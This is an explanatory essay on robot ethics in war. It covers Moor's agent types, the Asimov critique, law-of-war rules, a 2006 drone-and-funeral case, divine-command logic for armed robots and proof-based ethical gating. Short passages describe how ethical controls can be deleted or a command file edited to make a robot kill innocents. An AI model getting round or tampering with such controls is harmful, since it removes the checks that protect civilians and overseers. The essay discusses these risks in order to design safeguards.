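# Robot ethics in war: divine commands, programmed rules and value-sensitive design

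## What robot ethics covers and what war asks of a machine

Robot ethics is the study of moral questions about robots, including how people should design and use them and what moral rules, if any, to build into them. It covers robots in hospitals, homes and on roads, but its hardest questions come from war. A delivery robot that kills a pedestrian has malfunctioned or been misused, but a military robot that kills a man with a rifle may have done what its operators wanted. The argument is then about whether he was a permissible target and how the shot harmed the people near him. These questions are even harder for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them.

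The philosopher Asaro (2006), in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, pointed out that "ethics in robotics" can mean the ethical system built into a robot, the ethics of the people who design and use robots, or the ethics of how people treat robots. If a robot's software stops it from firing on a hospital, that restraint is part of the ethical system built into the robot. The ethics of designers and users covers whether the engineers tested the software properly and whether an officer should have sent the robot there at all. The ethics of how people treat robots includes whether a sufficiently advanced robot would have rights, and it has played little part in the military debate.

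Asaro thinks nobody can answer one of these questions well while ignoring the others, because people and machines act jointly, as a "socio-technical system". Behind this view is a worry that treating a robot as a moral agent too soon would let its makers and users escape blame. Nobody holds a hurricane responsible for the people it kills, but a robot is an artefact, so the people who make and use it are responsible for what it does. Asaro therefore starts from legal liability rather than moral theory, because courts already divide responsibility for a harm among people and companies without first settling which moral theory is true.

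### Machines with ethical effects and machines that reason about ethics

Machine ethics is the part of robot ethics concerned with making machines that choose morally acceptable actions themselves. How ambitious that goal is depends on what counts as an ethical machine. The usual classification comes from the philosopher James Moor.

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor (2009) defined an "ethical impact agent" as any machine whose actions do good or harm, whether or not anyone intended it. A digital watch is one if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. An "implicit ethical agent" has moral considerations built into its design, usually for safety. For example, a cockpit alarm warns the pilot that the ground is near, though nothing in the alarm represents a moral principle. An "explicit ethical agent" holds general principles, applies them to different situations and finds a reasonable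 resolution when they conflict. A normal adult human is the standard example of a "full ethical agent", which also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about things).

In Moor's terms, a landmine is only an ethical impact agent. A missile that disarms itself when it loses its target is an implicit ethical agent. A robot that checks a proposed shot against a set of rules, and can resolve conflicts between those rules, would be an explicit ethical agent. Moor thought research should aim for explicit agents, because full ethical agents may never exist and implicit ones are "too little" for machines that work among civilians.

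Not everyone accepts Moor's classification. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argued that Moor's weaker "ethical agents" are not agents at all. The border between implicit and explicit agents is also unclear, and Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) examined it in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*. A program that looks up "no firing near cemeteries" could be seen as reasoning about ethics, or as a cockpit alarm with a longer list of rules. Much of the software that researchers have proposed for military robots is close to that border. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), the roboticist Alan Winfield answered "not very" about a small robot he had built on the model of Asimov's fiction. He accepted a philosopher's verdict, however, that the robot was ethical in a limited sense because it chose its actions by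 their consequences.

Moor added that people may have good reason not to let a machine make a decision even when it is competent to make it. Showing that a robot picks targets as well as a soldier does would therefore not settle whether it should pick them.

### From Asimov's laws to the Navy report

Most people's first idea of robot ethics comes from Isaac Asimov's short stories, in which robots obey three laws. They must not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. They must obey human orders unless that breaks the first law, and they must protect themselves unless that breaks either of the other two. The stories are largely about how the laws go wrong, and researchers have mostly used the laws as a point of contrast.

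The most thorough military critique of Asimov's laws is *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a report for the US Office of Naval Research. It shows that each repair to the laws creates a new problem. A robot that does not know a glass of water is contaminated can serve it and harm someone unintentionally. Asimov's later wording forbids only harm the robot knows about, but then a criminal can split a bombing among several robots, with one placing the dynamite and another lighting the cord, so that none of them knows it is causing harm. The "inaction" clause would have robots constantly interrupting people to reduce small risks. Without that clause, a robot could start an automatic firing sequence, watch a civilian wander into the line of fire and let the sequence run. The laws cannot work in war at all, because the first law forbids harming people and commanders will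 send armed robots to use lethal force against them.

Robot ethics is a young field. The Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio coined the word "roboethics", and researchers held the first international symposium under that name in Sanremo in January 2004. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson edited a journal issue on machine ethics in 2006, according to the encyclopedia article *Machine ethics*. The Navy-funded report followed in December 2008. In 2012 its three authors published an edited volume, *Robot Ethics*, with chapters on the military, law, medicine and care.

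*Robots in War* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2009), the published version of the study, lists pressures that make it fairly clear why the Navy's research office wanted it. Congress had set a target for one-third of ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. In October 2007 a semi-autonomous South African army cannon malfunctioned and killed nine friendly soldiers. Human soldiers' conduct was also a concern. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, about 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating a non-combatant unnecessarily, and fewer than half said they would report a team member for unethical behaviour.

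That last finding shaped the authors' standard, which was that a robot should break the law of war less often than human soldiers do, even if it sometimes made mistakes. They thought this a low bar but an important one. A robot without anger would not mistreat civilians out of anger, but it could still mistake a civilian for a fighter. The comparison is weak here because the survey gives no guide to how often that would happen.

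### The rules a military robot would have to follow

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) factsheet *What is international humanitarian law?* (2022) defines the law of war, also known as international humanitarian law, as rules that protect people who are not fighting or have stopped, and that limit weapons and tactics. The law's principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions govern attacks. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions IHL and the escalating conflict in the Middle East* (2026) explains that these principles are customary rules, so they bind every party to every armed conflict, including non-state groups.

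The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objects. Appearance does not determine what belongs in either category. Civilians who take a direct part in hostilities lose their protection from attack while they do so, according to the ICRC's casebook. Under the definition in the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, an object becomes military if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A farmhouse can therefore become a target when a mortar team moves in and stop being one when the team leaves.

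Under the rule of proportionality, expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Harm and advantage have no common unit, and the law has no rule for converting one into the other. Lin and colleagues described proportionality differently, as using no more force than the goal needs, and found it "easy to imagine" robots matching humans at it. Engineers know how to pose the problem of finding the smallest sufficient weapon, but the report's optimism does not extend to deciding whether destroying a bridge justifies killing four civilians.

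The rule of precautions in attack requires commanders to take steps to avoid or limit unintended harm to civilians, such as checking the target, choosing another weapon or time, or calling off the strike. The law also protects people who are *hors de combat* ("out of the fight") because they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to defend themselves. They lose that protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. A person's status can therefore change twice in a minute, and a machine would have to detect each change. It would also have to cope with deceit. ICRC's *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977), the treaty text that codifies many of these rules, forbids killing an enemy by faking surrender, wounds or civilian status, which suggests that some combatants try it.

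Rules of engagement are a military authority's orders on when, where and how a unit may use force in a given mission. They apply in addition to the law and can be stricter than it. They also change from mission to mission, so an engineer cannot permanently program them into a robot at the factory.

### An armed drone and a funeral

In July 2006 US forces in southern Afghanistan watched more than 100 men, whom they took to be Taliban fighters, standing in rows on open ground. Army officers wanted to attack with missiles from a Predator drone, according to NBC News, which put the number at 190. The forces kept watching, concluded that the men were in a cemetery and probably burying comrades killed earlier that day, and did not strike (CBS News, *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban*).

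To reach the same decision, a machine would first have to perceive human figures, their arrangement, any weapons and the graves, which is the easier part. It would then have to infer who the men were. The image could not establish that; the military's statement, quoted in Space Daily's *Growing Taliban Insurgency Stalks NATO*, based the identification on "credible intelligence". The machine would also have to infer that rows of men near a vehicle were at a funeral and not in a parade, and that a funeral may draw relatives and a cleric who have never fought.

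People find such inferences hard too. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* describes a Predator crew who saw cold spots on the chests of men in a pick-up truck. The pilot supposed that the men were hiding weapons under their clothes to prevent identification, so he treated the absence of a visible weapon as grounds for suspicion.

Small errors also add up in a crowd. Suppose, for illustration, that a system marks 190 men as fighters and each has a 5% chance of being a civilian. The expected number of civilians among them is then 190 × 0.05 = 9.5. To judge proportionality, the system would have to weigh those nine or ten civilian deaths against the advantage of destroying the unit, and assess whether waiting an hour would separate the fighters from the mourners. The military said it had decided not to strike "at that specific location and time", which is consistent with having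 considered a delay.

The law of war probably wasn't what stopped the strike. Fighters do not stop being fighters by attending a funeral, and Additional Protocol I requires respect for certain gravesites but does not give immunity to fighters standing among them. NBC attributed the decision to rules of engagement that barred attacks on cemeteries. The military gave no reason, though it claimed a higher moral standard than its enemies'. In 2009, a US airstrike in Pakistan targeted Taliban leaders as they gathered for an aide's funeral (Long War Journal, 2009). A robot with a fixed rule against striking funerals would have matched the 2006 decision but not the 2009 one.

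### Principles first or cases first

Designers can build moral behaviour into such a machine in two basic ways. Top-down design starts from a principle or theory and works out what a computer must calculate to follow it. For the drone, a programmer might write the rule "do not attack a target inside a cemetery" and have the software check the target's coordinates against a map. In bottom-up design, the system tries actions or studies examples, receives feedback on which were acceptable, and forms its own pattern of response. With this approach, the drone would train on thousands of past scenes, each labelled with a commander's verdict.

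An inspector can read a top-down rule before anyone deploys the robot, which is a real advantage in a military, where people act on orders. But the rules are hard to apply. Lin and colleagues asked how a robot told to prevent harm would know that a surgeon holding a knife over a wounded soldier was not about to stab him. Principles tend to be either so vague that people dispute what they mean in a given case or so rigid that they give the wrong answer in an unforeseen one. Replacing the rules with a single instruction to bring about the best consequences does not help much, because the robot would have to forecast the effects of every option and might not finish in time.

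Bottom-up systems handle variety better, and they have improved enormously since 2008, when the report called machine learning "rudimentary". But two of the report's objections still apply. A trained network does not come with an explanation of why it chose an action, and someone still has to decide what counts as a good answer. A drone trained on the verdicts of crews who treat hidden hands as hidden weapons will learn to do the same, and the funerals of 2006 and 2009 would give it opposite labels for similar scenes.

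Lin and colleagues favoured a hybrid of fixed rules and learning. They described the aim as a robot with a "virtuous partial character" that commanders send only into situations suited to it. For the near term, they would use the law of war and the rules of engagement in place of morality. The talk of virtue then adds little, because the robot would be a rule-following machine with learned perception, used only where its rules fit.

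### Where the moral judgement sits

The proposals for military robots differ most in who or what makes the moral judgement. In one group of proposals, the robot makes it. A programmer gives the robot an ethical code, and the robot checks its own actions against that code. The ethical governor, for example, is a software component that checks each proposed lethal action and can block it. In the cemetery case, the drone itself would determine that a prohibition applied and hold its fire.

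Another answer leaves the judgement with the commander. Lin and colleagues observed that if a robot has a "slave morality", free to choose its means but never its goals, every question about its ethics becomes a question about the ethics of the person giving the orders. They also expected a properly programmed robot to refuse unlawful orders, which conflicts with leaving the judgement to the commander, since the robot would have to judge which orders are lawful. Still, it is natural to hold commanders responsible. Superior orders have not been a complete defence since the Nuremberg trials, so Asaro overstated the case when he described a military practice in which senior officers answer for war crimes while soldiers who followed orders do not. But his description explains why armed forces have wanted a responsible human at the point of decision. In the cemetery example, the drone would report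 the rows of men and the graves, and an officer would decide.

People can also make this judgement earlier, during design. Value sensitive design is a method for turning the values of affected people into technical requirements. Engineers, lawyers and officers might decide years beforehand that the drone cannot fire on a gathering without a human order, or that its display must mark every known graveyard. The officer who later decides whether to fire at the cemetery then uses the information they chose to put on the screen. States negotiating over autonomous weapons are arguing about the broader question of what anyone may build or use at all.

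## Writing divine commands as logic for a robot

Somebody has to choose the ethical code that a robot checks its actions against, and most proposals for military robots take it from the law of war. *The Divine-Command Approach to Robot Ethics* (2012), a chapter by Selmer Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor, instead proposes governing a warfighting robot by divine commands written in a formal logic. Bringsjord and Taylor worked on logic-based AI at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute.

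Writing divine commands as logic for a robot illustrates a problem with every programmed code, though many readers will find the idea eccentric. The robot follows a rule that someone typed in, and it cannot consult the source that gives the rule its authority.

### What divine-command theory claims

Divine-command theory is the view that an act is morally required, permitted or forbidden because of what God commands. It comes in many versions, and the philosopher Philip Quinn fitted them into one schema, in which moral status M depends in way D on divine act A. The versions differ in what M, D and A stand for.

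M is usually obligation, permission or wrongness. Quinn (2005) explained in *Divine Command Theories of Ethics* that most philosophers who revived the theory in the late twentieth century applied it only to duty. Robert Adams, the best known of them, held that goodness also depends on God, but on what God is like rather than on what God commands.

The versions differ most over D. For Edward Wierenga, the dependence is causal, and God makes an act obligatory by commanding it. For Adams, being obligatory consists in being commanded. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Command Theory* describes a stronger version, which defines "obligatory" as "commanded by God", and a much weaker one, in which people learn the content of morality from God's commands, which match it but don't determine it.

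The divine act A is usually a command, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Voluntarism* points out that some theorists appeal to God's will instead. An engineer would prefer commands because people can write them down as sentences, while a programmer has nothing to encode if a divine wish is unspoken.

The core of the theory, as Quinn stated it, is that actions are obligatory if and only if, and just because, God commands them. A matching principle covers wrongness and prohibition. A programmer would have to turn both principles into code.

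### The Euthyphro problem

The classic objection to divine command theory comes from Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. In monotheistic terms, the question is whether God commands truth-telling, for example, because it is obligatory, or whether it is obligatory because God commands it.

If God commands an act because it is obligatory, then the obligation existed before the command. In that case God recognises right and wrong but does not create them, and divine command theory is false. If instead the command creates the obligation, then morality would rest on something arbitrary. As the seventeenth-century philosopher Ralph Cudworth objected, lying and cruelty would be obligatory if God commanded them.

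William of Ockham accepted this result, writing that theft and adultery would be obligatory if God commanded them. Adams read him charitably, as describing only a logical possibility that God's actual character rules out, but most philosophers still think a theory that leaves this possibility open is mistaken.

Adams replied by changing the theory. He proposed that an act is wrong if and only if it is contrary to the commands of a *loving* God. A God who commanded cruelty for its own sake would not be loving, and disobeying such a God would not be wrong. In *Divine Command Metaethics Modified Again*, Adams (1979) added that this is a necessary truth, but that nobody could discover it by analysing the word "wrong". He drew on then-recent ideas about meaning and necessity from Saul Kripke, Hilary Putnam and Keith Donnellan. The usual example is that water is necessarily H2O, but it took chemistry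 to find that out. Similarly, analysis shows only that wrongness is whatever property best fills a certain role. Theists can then claim that this property is being contrary to a loving God's commands.

Quinn defended a similar position. If goodness depends on God's unchanging nature, that nature limits what God can command, and God may be unable to command lying. Quinn could then accept Cudworth's conditional, that lying would be obligatory if God commanded it, because God could never command it. Critics ask why God's character should be the standard of goodness. William Alston answered that every explanation of goodness stops somewhere, and that stopping at God is no more arbitrary than stopping at an abstract principle.

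Alston's answer seems fair. But all these replies rely on God's character rather than on the commands, and a robot would have only the commands.

### The command to Abraham

In Genesis, God commands Abraham to kill his innocent son Isaac. The story is awkward for Adams because it seems to show a loving God commanding something terrible. Adams, like Kant, held that whatever command Abraham thought he heard did not come from God. Kierkegaard held instead that God did give the command, so killing Isaac would not have been wrong. Quinn (2002), in *Obligation, divine commands and Abraham's dilemma*, argued that Adams had not shown that the Kantian solution was better.

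The disagreement is about how to treat a command that conflicts with everything else one believes about right and wrong. Kant and Adams use their moral beliefs to test whether the command is genuine, while Kierkegaard's Abraham lets the command override his. A robot's designer would have to choose one of these approaches, which is a serious decision if the robot is armed.

### From Quinn and Chisholm to LRT*

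Bringsjord's group had been arguing since the mid-2000s that builders should select an ethical code, express it in a deontic logic (a formal logic for reasoning about what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden) and have the robot reason with it. The group argued in part that ethicists already work this way, stating theories and dilemmas in sentences and drawing conclusions from them. The method does not determine which code the builders select. It is hard to see why they should be allowed to use a utilitarian's principle but not a religious believer's, and many soldiers, voters and engineers are believers. The group's later work supports this reading of the method as neutral. The publication list of the RAIR Lab (2022), Bringsjord's laboratory at Rensselaer, includes papers on automating the doctrine of double effect, on robots that sacrifice themselves and on "virtuous machines".

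The argument from neutrality shows only that a religious code is as easy to formalise as a secular one. It does not settle whether anyone should arm a machine that runs on such a code, and the people the machine targets may have a different religion or none.

Bringsjord and Taylor's logic, called LRT*, draws on two philosophical sources. Quinn's book *Divine Commands and Moral Requirements* (1978) rigorously formulated several versions of divine command theory. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm contributed the idea that one state of affairs can *require* another. Making a promise, for example, requires keeping it. Further facts can override the requirement. If keeping the promise would mean leaving an injured man by the road, then the promise and the injury together no longer require keeping it. All things considered, a person ought to do what some actual state of affairs requires,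 as long as no other actual fact overrides that requirement.

Chisholm's "requires" relation suits divine-command theory because it partly captures Quinn's "just because". An ordinary "if and only if" shows only that commands and obligations occur together, while "requires" has a direction, from the command to the act. A theorist can write that God's commanding an act requires the act, and add that nothing overrides a requirement from that source.

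The robot in the chapter is potentially lethal, and its design is purely top-down. It has to deduce what it may do from a set of supposed divine commands and some knowledge of the world.

### An illustration: the man who drops his rifle

The following example uses textbook deontic logic rather than the operators and axioms of LRT*. An armed robot faces a man who has thrown down his rifle and raised his hands. C(p) means "God commands that p" and O(p) means "it is obligatory that p".

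1. For every person x, if x has surrendered, then C(the robot does not fire on x).
2. For every p, if C(p), then O(p).
3. This man has surrendered.
4. So C(the robot does not fire on this man), from lines 1 and 3.
5. So O(the robot does not fire on this man), from lines 2 and 4.

The software derives lines 4 and 5, which are trivial. Line 1 is somebody's interpretation of a religious tradition, and line 2 is half of divine-command theory. Line 3 comes from cameras and a classifier. If the classifier mistakes the raised hands for a throwing motion, the proof never starts, and nothing in the logic would reveal the error.

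Line 1 involves a choice on which scripture gives no guidance. A programmer could just as naturally have put the whole rule inside the command, as C(if this man has surrendered, the robot does not fire on him). Line 2 would then give O(if he has surrendered, the robot does not fire on him). In standard deontic logic, the conclusion no longer follows from this, even when line 3 is true. The duty is now to make a conditional true, which the robot could do either by holding its fire or by shooting the man before he has time to raise his hands. To restore the conclusion, the programmer has to add a premise that the surrender is already settled, meaning that nothing the robot does now can change it, and a rule for deriving obligations from settled facts.

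Line 2 deliberately uses only half of the theory. Under Quinn's principles, an act is wrong if God prohibits it, and *only* if God prohibits it. Including the "only if" half would turn any gap in the list of commands into a permission. If nobody remembered to enter a prohibition on shooting medics, the robot could conclude that shooting medics is not wrong. The full theory may be safe for God's commands, since a theologian might reasonably hold that God forgets nothing, but it becomes dangerous when applied to a file containing only some of those commands, because programmers do forget things.

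### Who decides what God commanded

The robot gets its divine command from line 1, which a person wrote. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the content of divine commands varies with the religion and with the individual theorist. Members of the same religion can also disagree about what a command requires. Quinn cites the command to love one's neighbour, in Matthew's Gospel, as central to Christian ethics. Christian pacifists take it to forbid all killing, while Augustine and Aquinas thought that a Christian soldier could kill in a just war. The same verse would therefore produce a robot that never fires or one that fires in wars it is told are just, depending on the programmer's interpretation.

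A defence ministry could choose the commands by convening a panel of chaplains or taking a vote. Either might produce a decent set of rules, but their authority over the robot would then come from the panel or the ministry, not from God. Asaro's worry about letting designers escape blame applies with particular force here, because saying "the robot obeyed God" draws attention away from the people who approved its configuration file, whom a court can cross-examine.

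### How a general commandment reaches a particular man

Religious commands tend to be short. The best-known one that bears on weapons is the commandment in the Decalogue (the Ten Commandments) that English Bibles translate as either "you shall not kill" or "you shall not murder". Quinn used both renderings. His 1978 book describes a prohibition on killing, while his 2005 encyclopedia entry mentions the prohibition of murder. The difference is small for most purposes, but it matters a great deal for an armed robot. A robot with a rule against killing is useless as a lethal weapon. A robot with a rule against murder needs a definition of murder, which in war means unlawful killing, so the programmer has to go back to the law of distinction and proportionality. The divine command then adds authority to the law but no new information about whom the robot may shoot.

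In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of attempts to build moral reasoning into machines, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2020) found that this difficulty is common to all rule-based systems. If a machine follows a rule strictly, the programmer has to amend the rule for each exception, and the rule becomes extremely long. A rule against killing, for example, might exempt enemy combatants, but not those who have surrendered, unless they are only pretending to surrender, and it would still need many more exceptions. If the rule stays short, it may be at the wrong level of detail for a machine to interpret.

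Kevin Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy at West Point, thinks people underestimate how demanding it is to follow an abstract rule. *LAWS and the Law* names three obstacles for autonomous weapons: rules are of different kinds, words vary in meaning, and applying a rule can call for "global reasoning", in which almost any fact might matter. Schieman was writing about the laws of war, which lawyers have spent well over a century making more precise. Commandments written for shepherds and farmers are unlikely to be easier to apply. The Decalogue, for example, has no rule about funerals that a robot could have used in the Afghan cemetery case.

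### When commands conflict

Suppose a programmer enters two commands from the Christian tradition. The first forbids killing the innocent. The second, from Paul's letter to the Romans, requires people to be subject to the governing authorities. A commander, who represents those authorities, orders the robot to fire on a building with a family inside. If A stands for firing, the robot can derive O(not A) from the first command and O(A) from the second.

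Standard deontic logic includes a consistency principle, which says that an act cannot be both obligatory and forbidden (if O(A), then not O(not A)). The two derived obligations contradict this principle, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. A robot that acted on its proofs could therefore prove that it must fire on the building, that it must not, and that it must fire on the hospital next door.

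Quinn and the logician Bas van Fraassen thought that genuine conflicts were possible, with Abraham as the leading example, and proposed dropping the consistency principle. An unpublished draft paper, *Impossible Commands*, sets out what else must be dropped. Most deontic logics also have a principle of agglomeration, by which O(A) and O(B) together give O(A and B). Applied to the two conflicting duties, it gives an obligation to fire and not to fire, which no one can fulfil. Most also have a principle of closure, by which an obligation to do something extends to whatever logically follows from doing it. Since everything follows from a contradiction, everything becomes obligatory and nothing is permissible. To prevent this, the logician has to give up agglomeration, closure or the idea that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. The draft regards each of these as too great a loss and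 concludes that God could not issue such commands.

Without agglomeration, a robot with a duty to guard a bridge and a duty not to shoot civilians cannot infer that it should guard the bridge without shooting civilians. Without closure, a duty not to shoot anyone who has surrendered does not imply a duty not to shoot a particular man who has surrendered. If the designer keeps both principles but allows duties that are impossible to fulfil, every action becomes both required and forbidden.

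Another option is to rank the commands, or to let one requirement override another, as Chisholm did. People reason in roughly this way, and it avoids the logical explosion. However, Tolmeijer and colleagues note that an order of importance can be hard to determine, and that ranking assumes someone has identified all the relevant rules in advance. Ranking also poses a theological difficulty. If nothing overrides a divine command, then two conflicting commands cannot override each other, and the programmer has to decide which one God considered more important.

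Abraham's dilemma also arises in software when a new command contradicts the old ones. A designer who sides with Kant and Adams would add a filter that rejects any command to kill an innocent person, on the ground that God would not have given it. A designer who sides with Kierkegaard would let the new command through. An armed force would be unlikely to accept the second design, because anyone who could write to the command file, including an enemy hacker, could have innocent people killed. But the filter needs a standard of right and wrong that does not depend on the commands it tests. The robot's morality would then rest on that standard rather than on the commands, which is the first half of the Euthyphro problem.

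### Whether the logic needs the theory to be true

The proofs can be valid whether or not God exists. A proof is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and the steps in the surrender example meet that test either way. If God does not exist, line 1 is false for anyone who has surrendered, and the proof no longer supports its conclusion, but the robot would still hold its fire. The software would run in exactly the same way if "God commands" were replaced throughout with "the Geneva Conventions require" or "the chaplain says".

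An atheist could therefore build the robot, and could even welcome it if the commands were good. A believer who accepts only the weak version of the theory, in which God's commands inform people about morality without determining it, could use it just as well. The letter in Quinn's schema that matters most to philosophers, D, does not affect what the machine does.

The truth of the theory does matter to the reasons for trusting line 2. If Adams is right, whatever a loving God commands is obligatory. But line 2 in the robot applies to whatever the file *represents* as commanded by God, and nobody has a theory on which that is always obligatory. Adams and Quinn defend the theory against the charge of arbitrariness by appealing to God's nature, which God has necessarily. A file has no such nature, so if someone edits it to command cruelty, the robot will derive a duty to be cruel. Cudworth's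 objection, which Quinn could accept calmly in the case of God, describes an ordinary software failure in the robot.

### Buddhist robots and selectable theories

The chapter just before it in Lin, Abney and Bekey's *Robot Ethics* (2012), James Hughes's "Compassionate AI and Selfless Robots", also makes a religious proposal. Hughes started from Buddhist psychology, in which a mind is made up of components such as bodily form, sensation and perception. He argued that a machine would need sensory contact with the world, attraction and aversion, and something like a craving self before it could learn compassion and wisdom and eventually get beyond the self. He compared such machines to children, who can grow morally by degrees, and held that the machines' makers would have a duty to help them do so. He also asked whether it would be ethical to create a being that suffers.

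Hughes's approach is bottom-up, while Bringsjord and Taylor's is top-down. His approach avoids the problems of scope and conflicting operators because the robot does not deduce its duties from a list. But it requires a machine with an inner life, which nobody knows how to build on purpose or how to recognise. It is also a very poor fit for war. An army that raised a robot capable of craving and suffering would have obligations to it, and these would be hard to reconcile with sending it to be shot at. A truly compassionate robot might also be a poor weapon. The divine-command robot is much closer to something a defence ministry could order, mainly because it requires so little of the machine.

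Later researchers separated the choice of ethical theory from the machine's basic design. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020) offers divine-command theory as one of several options, including hedonism, which counts an action as right if it increases pleasure and decreases pain. The paper uses a Christian version based on the Ten Commandments and takes an inclusive view of who deserves moral consideration, since Christians differ on that. In its account, God provides knowledge of morality, gives morality its meaning, and motivates people with eternal reward and punishment. The last role does not apply to a robot, which follows its rules without needing such motivation.

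Tolmeijer and colleagues call systems that leave the ethical theory open "configurable", meaning that the person who implements the system for a given use chooses the theory. This has some appeal for a household robot, because a religious family could have a machine that respects its beliefs, and the family would live with most of the results. On a battlefield, the choice affects people who had no say in it. A sincere believer may also object to configurable systems, since someone who thinks God's commands are the source of all obligation does not see them as one option alongside others such as hedonism.

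The law of war also limits the choice of religious code, since no setting may permit what the law forbids. A religious code can therefore only add restrictions, as rules of engagement often do. This is a modest but workable use for divine commands. For example, a state could forbid its robots to fire on a day of worship or near a shrine, even when the law would allow it.

### Pope Leo XIV's appeal to people

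A religious argument about weapons can also address the people who build and use them. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI (*Pope Leo's Lent warning cites landmark AI teaching*, Newsweek, November 2026). On October 30, 2026, shortly before the November conference on autonomous weapons in Geneva, he told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility (*Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, Catholic World News, October 2026).

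Leo's position is close to Asaro's, and people can accept it without accepting his theology. It also suggests that better logic would not solve the problem, because a robot that derived every shot correctly from genuine commandments would still fail his test if no human oversaw the decision to use force. How much oversight he requires is less clear. He would surely be satisfied if an officer approved each shot, but perhaps not if an officer had only approved the list of commandments a year earlier. Leo added that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, and that the world now needs institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice.

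## Proving that an action is permitted before the robot takes it

The divine-command logic LRT* is one application of a method that works with any moral code people can write down precisely. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) proposed that a robot should perform an action only if software can first prove that the action is permissible under a code humans have selected. Engineers usually decide whether to trust a machine by testing it, but a robot can pass every test and still go wrong on the next case. A proof covers every case its premises describe, which matters for an armed robot because engineers can't test it in every situation it might face in battle.

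### From a code in English to a theorem prover

The obligation operator O is enough to define the other moral labels. An act p is forbidden if O(not p), and it is permitted if it is not forbidden. Acts that are neither obligatory nor forbidden are optional.

Standard deontic logic applies these labels to states of affairs, so "It ought to be that the wounded man gets morphine" does not identify who must give it to him. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore used a logic developed by John Horty, which can assign a duty to a particular robot. It has one operator for "this agent sees to it that p" and another for "this agent ought to see to it that p".

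In this method, people first choose an ethical code, which can combine theories, such as a utilitarian rule for painkiller doses and a strict prohibition on mercy killing. Logicians translate the code into formulas. They add general truths, such as that if A is later than B and B is later than C, then A is later than C, and local facts, such as the building's floor plan. Before each significant action, a program called a theorem prover searches for a proof that the action is permissible. If the software cannot settle the matter, the robot stops and human overseers work on the problem with an interactive version of the prover. The proofs use a style close to ordinary argument so that the overseers can read them.

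Because the robot must prove that an action is permitted before taking it, it won't take an action that its code fails to cover. For a weapon, this is a safer default than allowing whatever the programmers forgot to prohibit.

### Two robots in a hospital

The paper's worked example is set in an intensive care unit at night, where two robots each look after a patient. The first robot's patient is on life support and is expected to recover. The robot could end her life support so that five people on waiting lists can have her organs. The second robot's patient is in severe pain and needs a very expensive drug, which the robot could delay to save the hospital money.

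The authors ranked the four possible outcomes. The best is that neither robot does its bad act, and the worst is that both do. If only one of them does, ending life support is worse than delaying the drug. They then compared four codes, J, O, J* and O*, on the assumption that the robots always carry out their duties. (The letter O here is the name of a code, not the obligation operator.)

| Code | Duty of the first robot | Duty of the second robot | Does the best outcome follow? |
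|---|---|---|---|
| J | End life support | None stated | No |
| O | None stated | Do not delay the drug | No |
| J* | End life support | Delay the drug | No |
| O* | Do not end life support | Do not delay the drug | Yes |

Code O's failure is the most instructive because it comes from an omission rather than a wicked rule. The code gives the first robot no duty about life support, so the prover cannot derive that the patient survives. A human reader could easily miss that gap in a code with hundreds of rules. Finding such gaps before anyone switches the robot on is probably the most useful thing the method does.

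The prover picked O* because O* leads to the outcome the authors had already labelled best, so the example does not show that software can work out which code is right. If a hospital accountant had ranked the outcomes by cost, the same procedure could have picked J*.

### Duties that arise from wrongdoing

Bringsjord and colleagues admitted that their method assumed a world in which everyone behaves well. It requires robots to take only permissible actions and to perform their obligatory ones, but it does not cover what to do after someone breaks a rule. The robots' human colleagues will sometimes break rules, and so will the enemy in a war.

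The logical difficulty goes back to a paradox Chisholm published in 1963. Suppose that Jones, a surgeon, ought to perform a lifesaving operation. It ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient he is going to. If he does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will. He does not operate. The first two statements give Jones a duty to tell the patient, and the last two give him a duty not to. Standard deontic logic does not allow both duties, so the software derives a contradiction from an ordinary situation.

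Armies have many duties of this kind. A unit ought not to fire on civilians, but if it does, it ought to treat any it wounds. The group's later logic ties each obligation to a situation, so "given that he is not operating, he ought not to say he will" no longer conflicts with the duty to operate. The group says this blocks the standard contradictions.

### An ethical layer that added software cannot bypass

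Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015), in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, argued that an ethics program is of little use if it is just one module among many, because after the robot leaves the laboratory, someone can remove the program or install another module that ignores it. They imagined terrorists stealing a NATO robot and deleting its excellent ethical controls.

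Their solution is an "ethical substrate", a layer of the operating system that sits between the robot's planning software and its sensors and motors. Every plan must pass through it before the robot acts. The layer also checks each new module before the robot accepts it. Ronald Arkin's constraints on lethal force work at a similar point, just before the weapon fires.

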